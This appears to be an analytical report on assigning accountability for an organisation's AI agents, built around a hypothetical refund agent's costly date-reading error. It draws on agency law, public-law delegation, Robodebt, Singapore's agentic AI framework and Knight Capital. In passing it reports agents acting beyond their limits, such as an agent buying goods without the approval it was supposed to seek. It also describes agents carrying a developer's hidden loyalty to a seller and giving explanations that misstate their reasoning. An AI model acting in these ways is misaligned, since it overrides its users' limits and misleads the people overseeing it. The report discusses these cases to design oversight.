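The customers who received the $48,000 weren't harmed, so the rules about compensating outsiders don't apply. Under agency law, the retailer's natural claim would be against whoever read the dates carelessly, but an AI sub-agent read them. The duty to pass on important facts doesn't help either. A human reader who noticed a strange date format would have to mention it, but Kolt writes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know".

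Defenders of the task view can reply that this is why the delegator should answer. That is persuasive for the retailer, which chose to use an agent it couldn't sue, but less so for the clerk, who didn't make that choice.

Some scholars propose giving AI agents legal personality. Desai and Riedl oppose this because companies could use it to limit their own liability. They see Air Canada as having tried to do so. If an AI agent had no assets, a customer with a claim against it would recover nothing.

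### Developers as shadow principals

Companies other than the retailer also shape how the agent behaves. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that the developers who design, build and market AI agents persistently and extensively influence what the agents do, mostly in ways hidden from users. She calls these developers "shadow principals" and argues that current agency law can't properly account for their role, and that their presence undermines the law's purpose.

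Desai and Riedl give an example of how this could hurt a user. The user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. It pays $350, although another seller has the identical model for $300. The developer may have trained the agent on values that favour the first seller, or may earn a commission. The agent has followed the instruction, and the user has no reason to suspect overpaying by $50. A human legal agent who took a secret commission would break the duty of loyalty.

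Desai and Riedl also examine the rules that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which ranked the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer building on it, then the user's. Desai and Riedl conclude that an agent which followed the deploying company's instructions over the user's would legally be the company's agent. This order mostly favours the retailer, because its instructions outrank the customer's. But the model developer's training comes before both. A model trained to be accommodating might approve doubtful refunds without anyone at the retailer having asked for leniency.

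Lee's argument is a good reason for developers to share liability, but a weaker reason to excuse the delegator, since Lee describes the developers' influence as incomplete. The model developer didn't choose to automate refunds or set the $500 limit. A retailer whose human buyer was taking a secret commission would still have to honour the buyer's contracts with innocent sellers.

### What the clerk could have done

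The most damaging objection is that the person who delegates a task often can't see or change how the agent does it. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to put it right. Relevant evidence would include a party's access to safety tests, its power to alter the agent, and its money. Kolt has companies and users in mind, but the same criteria are useful inside an organisation. The clerk can't see the purchase dates, alter the agent or repay $48,000. The retailer as a whole is far better able to do all three.

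Agency law doesn't imply that the clerk is responsible either. The Restatement calls two people who work for the same principal "coagents", and one coagent doesn't normally answer for the other's mistakes. The retailer chose the refund agent and gave it to the clerk to use, so by analogy the clerk is more like the agent's colleague than its principal. The retailer is the principal, and a rule that holds the principal responsible doesn't settle which of its staff should own the result.

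Ownership by task also divides up failures that have a single cause. Suppose the retailer had 30 clerks, each passing on one batch of 100 cases. Each clerk's batch would include about 20 bad refunds, a loss of $1,600. If each credential stopped the agent once a batch ran $1,000 above normal, each batch could lose $960 before the next refund triggered the limit. With all the batches running at once, the retailer could lose $28,800, compared with about $10,000 under a single limit for the whole day.

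A defender could reply that the retailer should show the clerk more. Desai and Riedl propose that an agent explain how it has understood a job before it does anything irreversible, so that the user can correct it. The refund agent could show the clerk a summary of each batch before paying. A clerk who usually saw 60 payments in a batch of 100 might have asked why there were 80. This is an advantage of working at the level of the task, because the error is much easier to notice in the total than in any single refund.

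An explanation can also mislead. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, and that users may trust it too much. Here the agent would have explained, with no apparent intent to deceive, that the purchases were recent. The clerk can fairly answer for sending the right cases with the right goal and for acting on a warning like the jump in payments, but that is much less than answering for everything the agent does.

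### Using agency law as a design guide

Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They would instead use the law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both. Where the law relies on a legal agent's fear of being sued, a computer system can often block the forbidden action through its API, the interface through which other programs make requests.

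They would also add loyalty and disclosure to the aims developers train models for, which commonly include helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. An agent trained this way would avoid conflicts of interest and reveal that it was acting for someone else. Lee would instead change agency law to account for developers. The two proposals are compatible, since better training could reduce hidden conflicts while the law determined who was liable for those that remained.

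Training alone is probably not enough. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but Desai and Riedl cite a reporter who said it bought him a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking. A spending limit in the shop's payment system would have been more dependable.

The clerk can't install most of these safeguards. The engineering lead would have to set up the payment system to refuse unauthorised refunds, and the finance manager would have to decide which refunds to authorise.

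## The view that the author of the standing policy answers

The finance manager never saw the 600 bad refunds, but the agent was applying his rules when it paid them. On this view, whoever writes the standing policy answers for what happens when an agent applies it. Governments have relied on a similar idea for decades, because statutes often give one office-holder the power to make far more decisions than one person could make.

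### How one minister makes thousands of decisions

Public law starts from the rule that a delegate may not delegate (*delegatus non potest delegare*). According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), a briefing for government departments, a person who receives a power from parliament must normally exercise it personally. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, adds that improper delegation may let the person chosen to exercise a power avoid responsibility.

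Government could not function if the rule were taken literally. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had ordered it. The power belonged to the Commissioners of Works, and the company argued that one of them should have made the decision personally. The English Court of Appeal disagreed, and Lord Greene wrote that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them".

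The Australian Government Solicitor finds two grounds in the judgment. The first is administrative necessity, since ministers have too many powers to use them all in person. The second is that the minister remains responsible to parliament for what officials decide. A company with a busy AI agent can easily show necessity, but it meets the second ground only if someone accepts responsibility for what the agent decides.

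The High Court of Australia applied the same reasoning to tax in *O'Reilly v State Bank of Victoria Commissioners* (1983). The case concerned notices requiring people to hand over information and documents. The Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to issue them to Deputy Commissioners, and ordinary staff were using it on the Deputies' behalf. The court accepted this, observing that neither the Commissioner nor a Deputy could deal personally with millions of tax assessments, and that trying to would reduce tax administration to chaos.

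Judges have been less willing to excuse officials from deciding personally when there were few decisions to make. In a 2008 case, the Federal Court of Australia considered the power of a crime agency's chief executive to disclose information to other bodies. The court had no evidence that disclosures were too frequent for the chief executive or a senior delegate to consider personally, so it required one of them to do so.

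### Delegates and authorised officers

A delegate uses her own discretion and signs in her own name, and the decision is legally hers. The person who delegated the power can give her guidelines but can't dictate the result, unless a statute allows it. An officer authorised under the *Carltona* principle acts as the office-holder's "alter ego". He signs in the office-holder's name, and the law treats his act as the office-holder's own. (Some Australian statutes also create "authorised officers" with powers in their own right. They are closer to delegates, and "authorised officer" here means only the *Carltona* kind.)

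*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, involved both arrangements. Parliament had given the Commissioner the power to cancel interest on late tax, and the Commissioner had delegated that power to the Deputy Commissioner. An officer in Hobart had authority to use the power in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

An AI agent would make a poor delegate, because a delegate answers for her own decisions and an agent can't. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) makes this argument about machine-learning systems in government. Delegation transfers legal accountability to the delegate, and technology can't yet hold it, whereas under *Carltona* responsibility stays with whoever already held it. A delegate would also be free to treat the refund policy as a non-binding guideline, and the retailer wants to tell its agent what to do.

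The agent is therefore more like an authorised officer, but the likeness is incomplete. Courts expect the officer to be suitable for the work. In a case about deportation notices, the judges were satisfied with two immigration inspectors who had 22 and 24 years of experience. Casale suggests that a court could instead assess a system's technical quality, perhaps by checking how consistent its outputs are. An official can also warn the minister that a rule is producing absurd results, but an agent might do so only if someone has designed it to.

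The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr doubt that courts would treat the use of an algorithm as delegation. As Casale reports their argument, machines have no interests of their own, officials keep ultimate control over the software's aims, and algorithms typically work as measuring tools. Casale replies that a learning system can change its inferences as new data arrive, in ways officials can't see. This reply is weaker for the refund agent if its model stays fixed between versions. Still, the agent chooses between readings of a rule, which a measuring tool doesn't do. The disagreement matters less for ownership than for legal theory, because the office-holder answers both for a tool she uses and for an officer who acts in her name.

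Sales is more cautious than Casale. He says that nobody can assume the *Carltona* principle extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person covers delegation to software. A public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way, especially where no person takes part in individual cases. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, likewise notes that public law by default attributes responsibility for statutory powers to a human being.

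Butler (2025) makes a different criticism in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*. Butler argues that the rule against delegation was ostensibly meant to keep discretion, and so political accountability, with the proper decision-maker, but has become a permissive doctrine that facilitates a great deal of delegation. Butler concludes that the rule faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithmic decisions.

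The retailer has no statute to satisfy, so it can declare that the agent acts in the finance manager's name. Butler's criticism still applies, because the manager could sign the declaration, never look at the results and remain responsible on paper for 3,000 cases a day.

### Decisions the office-holder must make personally

In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. Adams twice tried to escape and received prison sentences for both attempts. Decades later he learned of a 1974 legal opinion that the Secretary of State should probably have considered the case personally, and there was no evidence that the Secretary had done so.

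In the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), five judges unanimously quashed the convictions. The legislation allowed detention where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. A separate paragraph allowed junior ministers to sign the order, which suggested that making it was a different job. The power was also "momentous", since it allowed detention without trial and possibly without end. And the work was manageable, because a later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, had considered every such order himself. (Parliament legislated in 2023 to validate these orders retrospectively.)

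Lord Kerr's provisional view was that courts should look at the framework and language of the legislation and the gravity of the consequences, rather than presume that officials may act for a minister. Landmark Chambers, a set of English barristers, suggested that government might need to reconsider any general assumption that officials can act unless the statute clearly forbids it.

The retailer can likewise ask how serious each of the agent's powers is and how often the agent would use it. Paying $80 for a kettle is minor and happens all day. Banning a customer for suspected fraud is serious and might happen twice a week, so a person can reasonably make that decision. The same two considerations led to the checkpoint for refunds above $500. A policy owner has to decide which matters the policy should not cover, and answers for that choice too.

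### Whether a computer's output is a decision

The taxpayer in *Pintarich* owed about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The Hobart officer keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer produced a letter in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer didn't read the letter before it went out. Relying on it, the taxpayer borrowed money and paid that amount on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed most of the interest.

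All three judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would clear the debt. But two held that the office had not decided to cancel the interest. In their view, a decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it through an outward act. The officer had never reached a conclusion on the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

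Justice Kerr (no relation to Lord Kerr) dissented. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because automated systems already made decisions without human thought. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a letter by pointing to what they had privately been thinking. He doubted the majority's expectation that such situations would be rare. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

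Under the majority's test, a decision requires a human mental process, so the refund agent makes no decisions, and the nearest ones were made by the people who wrote its rules and put it to work. This supports the policy view, but the test would also let an organisation disown whatever its software sent out by mistake, leaving the person who relied on it to bear the loss. Anyone who wants the policy's author to answer for the agent should therefore side with Kerr on this point and treat everything the agent issues under the policy as the author's act.

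A more recent case, the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), involved AI directly. The operator of a residence for adults in care had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body, and an arbitrator rejected the claim as too late. According to *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, an account by the Toronto law firm Torkin Manes, lawyers then discovered that the arbitrator's reasons relied on articles and four court decisions that didn't exist. He had used AI to draft the reasons.

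The court set the award aside and found that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). The ground for annulment was his reliance on invented authorities, not the use of AI in itself, as Arbitration Matters explains in *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*. Torkin Manes reports that the court did not object to AI for research or administrative work, but held that the arbitrator had to write the reasons himself.

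The ruling has limited reach because the parties had chosen that arbitrator for his personal judgment, and people do not choose a shop for its finance manager's judgment. Because the parties chose him that way, the arbitrator's task was more like the Secretary of State's in *Adams* than like issuing tax notices.

### Robodebt: when the policy is the fault

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the software faithfully applied an unlawful policy. The government used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took a year's income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, they had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

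Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Averaging, which required only division and no AI, would give her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had honestly reported none. The scheme would then treat her as having claimed benefits while working.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

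The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way didn't comply with the legislation. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, developed the scheme anyway. The 2015 cabinet proposal left out the fact that the law would have to change. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

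Many people had formal authority over this policy, but the legal advice was in one department and the scheme in another. For more than four years, nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on the advice. Checking individual debts against the policy wouldn't have helped, since the debts followed from the policy. Tribunal members overturned debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed nor changed the rule, so each ruling helped only one person.

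Sales observes that administrative law mainly offers justice to individuals, while an automated system can repeat one mistake across many cases. He suggests that courts could group such cases and, where there are signs of a systemic fault, require the public body to explain how the system works. Inside an organisation, the policy's owner could have the same duty. Each reversed case would go to the owner, who would have to say whether the rule itself was wrong.

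### A written authority for the refund agent

Governments usually put delegations in writing. Australian instruments most often name a class of positions rather than individuals, so the authority passes to whoever next holds the position or acts in it during a holiday. The drafter can also delegate only part of a power by describing the class of matters delegated. Whoever gave the authority can still decide cases personally, and can change or withdraw the delegation. But a delegate can't pass on the power to delegate unless a statute allows it.

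An instrument for the refund agent could use the same features. The board would delegate refunds to the finance manager, who would then authorise the agent to act in his name, as the Deputy Commissioner authorised the officer in Hobart.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Office | The finance manager, or anyone acting in that office, authorises the refund agent to decide refund requests in the office's name |
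| Cases covered | Goods bought from the retailer no more than 30 days before the request, with a matching order record |
| Amounts | Up to $500 per refund, paid to the original card; the agent stops if the day's refunds run $10,000 above normal |
| Exclusions | A person decides cases involving suspected fraud, injury, two accounts for one customer, or a refusal that the customer disputes |
| Gaps | If the policy doesn't settle a case, the agent refers it to the finance manager's office and records the question |
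| Sub-agents | They may read order records but not decide cases, and the agent may not pass on its authority |
| Reserved powers | The finance manager may decide any case, and may change or withdraw this authority at any time |
| Review | The authority ends on 30 June 2027 unless the finance manager renews it after reading a sample of cases, all reversed refusals and the recorded gaps |

The review clause is the best protection against the empty signature that Butler's criticism brings to mind, because the agent loses its authority if the finance manager does nothing.

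He must also have made the policy himself. Casale cites an English case in which the housing minister's policy was to refuse planning permission whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court held that the housing minister had, in effect, let someone else decide. A finance manager who adopted a software supplier's default refund rules without reading them would be in much the same position.

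### What the agent adds to the policy

The main objection to this view is that no policy settles every case, so the agent ends up making policy of its own. The refund policy covers goods "bought" no more than 30 days earlier. A customer orders a kettle on 1 March, receives it on 10 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. She is too late if the 30 days run from the order, but not if they run from delivery.

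Clerks would probably disagree about this, and one of them would eventually ask which date to use. An agent may choose the delivery date and apply it to every similar case. If 2% of the 3,000 daily cases fall between the two dates, the agent would pay 60 refunds a day under a rule that nobody wrote. At $80 each, that is $4,800 a day, or about $864,000 over six months. The $10,000 limit wouldn't stop it, because these refunds would have been part of the normal total from the first day.

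Defenders of the view reply that the policy's owner answers for the gaps too. The finance manager chose the word "bought" and could have defined it. He could also have tested the agent on awkward cases before approving the policy, and he can read its decisions afterwards. If the owner answered only for the clear parts, he would have a reason to write vaguely. Canadian law contains a similar idea. Torkin Manes explains that even where a statute lets a delegate pass on a discretionary power, the delegate must supply "standards, rules and conditions" to guide whoever receives it, which an instruction to "refund whenever it seems fair" would not do.

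The reply is persuasive for gaps that the owner could have foreseen or has since had a chance to notice, but weaker for other gaps. The gaps clause works only if the agent identifies a case as unclear. An agent that confidently interprets "bought" as "delivered" will not refer the case.

Closing every gap with more rules creates the opposite problem, a policy too rigid for unusual cases. Public bodies with a discretion may follow a policy, but they must stay willing to hear someone whose case is unusual. Lawyers call refusing to do so "fettering" the discretion. Sales warns that automated systems may apply fixed criteria too rigidly to satisfy this duty, though he accepts that consistent policies can make government fairer and more predictable. A customer who spent the whole 30 days in hospital has a good argument for an exception. This duty doesn't bind the retailer, but the exclusion for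 disputed refusals at least sends her case to a person who can hear that argument.

The policy view is harder to apply to the day the date format changed. The finance manager's rule was clear and sensible, and the 600 purchases were outside it. With the instrument in force, the $10,000 limit would have capped the loss, and he could fairly answer for accepting a risk of that size. But rewriting the refund policy wouldn't have made the sub-agent read the dates correctly. And if the engineering lead installed a new model version that read "bought" differently, the refunds would change even though no one had changed the policy.

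## The view that each configured agent needs an owner

People who think the configured agent is the right unit of ownership would hold the engineering lead accountable for the refund agent, including any change a new model version makes to its refunds. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, from the analyst firm Forrester, gives a short version of this view, advising companies to give every agent a named owner who manages its lifecycle.

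The argument for this view is that the engineering lead controls the configuration and can inspect it, test it before it reaches customers, change it and switch it off. The lead also has only one configuration to look after, however many cases the agent handles.

This control is more useful because METR's results suggest that an agent tends to repeat its errors, so one repair can fix a whole group of cases. Switching the agent off can also prevent many errors at once. If the 600 bad refunds came evenly over a ten-hour day, stopping the agent after two hours would have saved the retailer $38,400 of the $48,000 it lost.

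The engineering lead also has to explain why they had no ordinary program in place that day to halt the agent on any impossible date. If the tool supplier had swapped the day and the month, about three purchases in five would have seemed to fall in a month that doesn't exist, because that share happens after the 12th. The AI model might have read those dates correctly and misread only the others, but the program would probably have caught the change within the first few cases.

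### Which changes need fresh approval

Singapore's government has published detailed guidance on what makes up an agent and how to manage changes to it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance, which recommends practices and is not a statute. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) launched it on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the world. IMDA issued version 1.5 in May after more than 60 companies had commented.

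IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight components of an agent: the model, instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, protocols for communicating with tools and other agents, controls, and logging. Each can change separately, and different people or companies may make the changes.

IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance what triggers a review. Triggers can include a model update, a modified tool, a change in the business setting, a drop in the agent's performance or a new regulation. IMDA suggests matching the review to the risk, with a light process for minor changes such as prompt refinements and a full governance review for material ones such as model updates or greater autonomy. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

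For the refund agent, the engineering lead might sort changes like this:

| Part | Needs fresh approval | Needs only a light review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any new version | None |
| Instructions | A different reading of "bought" | A friendlier greeting |
| Tools | A new tool, or a new output format from an old one | A faster server behind the same tool |
| Permissions | A refund limit above $500 | A lower limit |
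| Memory | Using notes from one customer's case in another's | Deleting old notes |
| Controls and logs | Raising the $10,000 stop, or logging less | An extra alert |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Changing "bought" to "delivered" in the agent's instructions looks like a prompt refinement, but it would add $4,800 a day in payouts. It is better to run the old and new configurations on the same 1,000 past cases and compare the results. If 2% of cases fall between the two dates, about 20 results would change, which would show the engineering lead that the edit wasn't minor. IMDA recommends running such tests several times because an agent can give different results on the same input.

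Memory is harder to control because an agent that writes notes for its own later use changes its configuration with every case, without anyone editing it. The owner can't approve each note, so they would have to approve rules on what the agent may store and for how long.

### How Singapore's guidance attaches people to agents

IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and that the organisation tie it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A central system should issue and track the identities. The organisation should also record the capacity in which an agent acts, for example on its own or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, a user shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than the user has, and the organisation should record each delegation.

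A supervising agent can't be held accountable, so naming one as the owner works only if its own entry leads to a person. Naming a department is also a weak choice for anyone who wants exactly one accountable person.

IMDA gives an example of how four groups within an organisation could divide the duties. Leaders set the goals, permitted uses and limits on data access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and try to break them. Users attend training, follow the usage rules and report faults. On a responsibility chart, most of these duties would be marked R, for responsible, so an organisation that copied them would still have to decide who is accountable, the A on the chart.

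PwC Singapore's contribution to the guidance adds a "use case owner". The firm uses three coordinated agents to draft research sections for internal reports, and the owner is accountable for responsible use of the application and for ensuring suitable human oversight. A separate team, the AI Factory, chooses the model, writes the prompts, configures the tools and watches for model changes. A risk team advises on controls, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

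PwC therefore makes the use case owner accountable for how the application is used, while the AI Factory controls its configuration. The owner can decide that the agents shouldn't draft a certain kind of report, but the AI Factory would have to fix a faulty prompt. If the engineering lead owned the refund agent simply because they had the most technical control, they might not ask whether the retailer should automate refunds at all.

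### Recording an owner in an identity system

Companies already use identity systems to record which employees may open which files. Microsoft has extended its system, Entra, to AI agents under the name Entra Agent ID. In its overview, Microsoft says that each agent identity should have a designated party accountable for the agent's actions, access and security. Its documentation describes the roles of three kinds of people whom an agent's record can name.

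The first is an "owner", Microsoft's term for a technical administrator, who can change the agent's settings and credentials and can disable, delete or restore it. A "sponsor" is a business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for whether it should continue to exist. Sponsors can disable the agent or request access for it, but can't change its settings. A "manager" is the person the agent reports to in the company hierarchy, and can request access for its user account but can't modify or delete it.

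Microsoft requires a sponsor when someone creates an agent identity, but a technical owner is optional. The retailer could register the refund agent with a customer-service manager as sponsor and without listing the engineering lead, which is nearly the reverse of what the configuration view recommends.

Microsoft's choice is sensible because a sponsor can judge during an incident whether the agent's behaviour is expected, and can have it suspended, without knowing how the sub-agent parses dates. Suspending the agent is enough to limit a loss. But someone has to find the fault before the agent restarts, so the retailer would do well to fill in both fields. The sponsor would answer for whether the agent runs, and the technical owner for whether it works as the retailer approved it.

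A completed sponsor field doesn't guarantee that anyone feels accountable. If a user creates an agent through an application and doesn't specify a sponsor, the system makes that user the sponsor. A junior engineer could become accountable for a refund agent just by setting it up. An agent identity can also have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has sponsor rights. The retailer would need its own rule making one of them answerable for the agent's decisions.

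### How many agents have no owner

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 about who controls agents' access. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 28% named security as the main owner, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% the identity team, while another 9% said there was no clear owner. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 15% were unsure who was responsible when an agent took an unintended action. Its headline says that at most companies nobody knows who owns agents' access, a much stronger claim than these figures support.

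The way agents sign in is more worrying. Only 36% of respondents said their organisation gave agents their own identities, while 43% said it used shared accounts and 31% said it let agents act under a human user's identity. (Respondents could choose several answers.) If the refund agent shares an account with the stock-control software, switching off the account stops both. Only 32% could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

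An organisation also can't assign an owner to an agent it doesn't know about. In a separate survey of 418 professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents.

Companies that sell identity products for agents sponsored both surveys, and one of them, Token Security, helped write the questions for the second. The surveys also don't show how much these unknown agents could do, and a forgotten script that summarises meetings matters less than one that can pay refunds.

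A register inside the company doesn't help outsiders much either. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, classified most AI agent sessions it saw on websites as legitimate. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that 97.7% of the legitimate sessions had no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. If a customer's own agent requests a refund, the retailer will usually have no reliable way to find its owner.

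### What regulators require of trading algorithms

For years, financial firms have had to assign people to automated systems. In the EU, a 2017 regulation under the MiFID II directive on financial markets requires someone designated by senior management to authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. A designated person must also review material changes to the live trading environment. The firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders in an emergency.

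The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. In 2018 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, told firms to keep inventories of their trading algorithms and make a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading. The Financial Conduct Authority also required firms to certify, at least once a year, that anyone who approved an algorithm was fit for the job.

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires controls that block erroneous orders and any order that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. This certification covers the controls around all of the broker's algorithms, whereas in Europe a named person approves each algorithm.

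### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order-routing servers was running old code. The regulator, the SEC, traced the fault back nine years in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller orders to send to exchanges. A function called Power Peg once did part of this work, and a counter stopped the small orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg.

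In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or software switch, that had activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

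The fault then developed quickly:

1. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
2. Seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg for 212 customer orders and, without the counter, kept sending small orders after it had filled them.
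3. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router.
4. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. More incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.
5. In about 45 minutes the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each of the 212 orders. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion.

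Much of this supports the configuration view. Knight meant to run one configuration on its eight servers but was running two. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. An owner who had to approve what was on all eight servers would have had a reason to compare them.

But the people trying to fix the router had the power to change its configuration, and their changes made the problem worse. They should have disconnected the router before looking for the fault. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do this. An owner of the refund agent should be given written instructions to stop it when payments look wrong, even if nobody yet knows why.

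Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Dividing ownership by configuration risks the same failure, because each owner may fix one system and have no duty to check the others. A firm-wide limit could have contained the 2012 loss, whichever system caused it.

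The firm was the order's only respondent. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. The payment was less than 3% of Knight's loss. Knight also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and its controls.

In its order, the SEC didn't charge the technician or the chief executive, but it found the chief executive's annual certification defective because it said Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications with a similar mistake. The reviews behind these nine signatures had never covered whether the router might malfunction.

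### When the supplier changes the model

A broker that writes its own trading algorithm decides when to change it, but the retailer rents its model from an outside developer, which could change the model without notice. The agent's name, register entry and owner would stay the same.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, discuss a hostile form of this problem, in which someone registers a trustworthy agent and then secretly swaps its model. They propose tying an agent's identity to a digital fingerprint of the model, a record of its normal behaviour, a set of cryptographic keys and a delegation from an accountable human. They argue that checking the agent's behaviour could detect a swap even if the issuer of its credentials had wrongly vouched for the new model.

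The behavioural check is the most useful part for the retailer, which probably can't inspect a rented model to take its fingerprint. The retailer could run the agent on 200 solved cases each morning. If a new model version decided 2% of cases differently, the test would have a 98% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.98^200). The engineering lead could also have the sub-agent look up an old order whose purchase date the retailer knows. On the day the date format changed, that lookup could have revealed the problem before the agent paid anyone.

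IMDA advises organisations to set out each side's obligations in their contracts with outside suppliers, and to reassess the deployment if gaps remain. The retailer could ask for notice of new versions and the right to keep an old one for a while. If the developer refused, the engineering lead would have to decide whether daily tests were enough protection. An owner can fairly answer for that decision, but not for the developer's decision to change the model.

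### Short-lived agents and departed owners

The refund agent might create a sub-agent for every case. That would be 3,000 sub-agents a day, each lasting a few seconds, and nobody could register them by hand and choose an owner for each. IMDA acknowledges that current authentication systems, which typically assume one unique individual, work poorly when agents create sub-agents.

Microsoft's answer is a "blueprint", which it describes as the parent definition from which individual agent identities are created. The retailer would approve one blueprint for sub-agents that read order histories, and each of the 3,000 would have an identity made from it. According to the security company Semperis, disabling a blueprint also disables every identity made from it, so the owner could still shut off all 3,000 sub-agents.

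This covers sub-agents that are copies of one another. It is less convincing if the main agent writes new instructions for each sub-agent, because each then has an untested configuration. The owner could still fix the model, tools and permissions in the blueprint and let only the instructions vary. A badly instructed sub-agent might then misread an order, but it couldn't pay a refund. The delegation credentials that South and colleagues propose could enforce the same limit.

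People also change jobs while their agents keep running. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that dormant agents keep their credentials and access to systems. Only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's larger survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

Microsoft advises companies to make sure an agent still has a sponsor when its current one moves or leaves, and allows a group to be the sponsor for this reason. A group remains when a member resigns, but each member can assume that another is watching the agent. The Australian practice of assigning authority to a post is better, since whoever fills the post takes on the agent. The retailer could also have the agent's credentials expire every six months unless its owner renews them, so that a forgotten agent would stop running.

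### The same configuration in another setting

Approving a configuration doesn't establish how it will behave everywhere. Suppose the retailer gives the refund agent, with its configuration unchanged, to its furniture department, where sofas arrive six weeks after the order. Because the 30-day refund window starts on the order date, the agent would refuse every customer who waited to see the sofa before asking for a refund.

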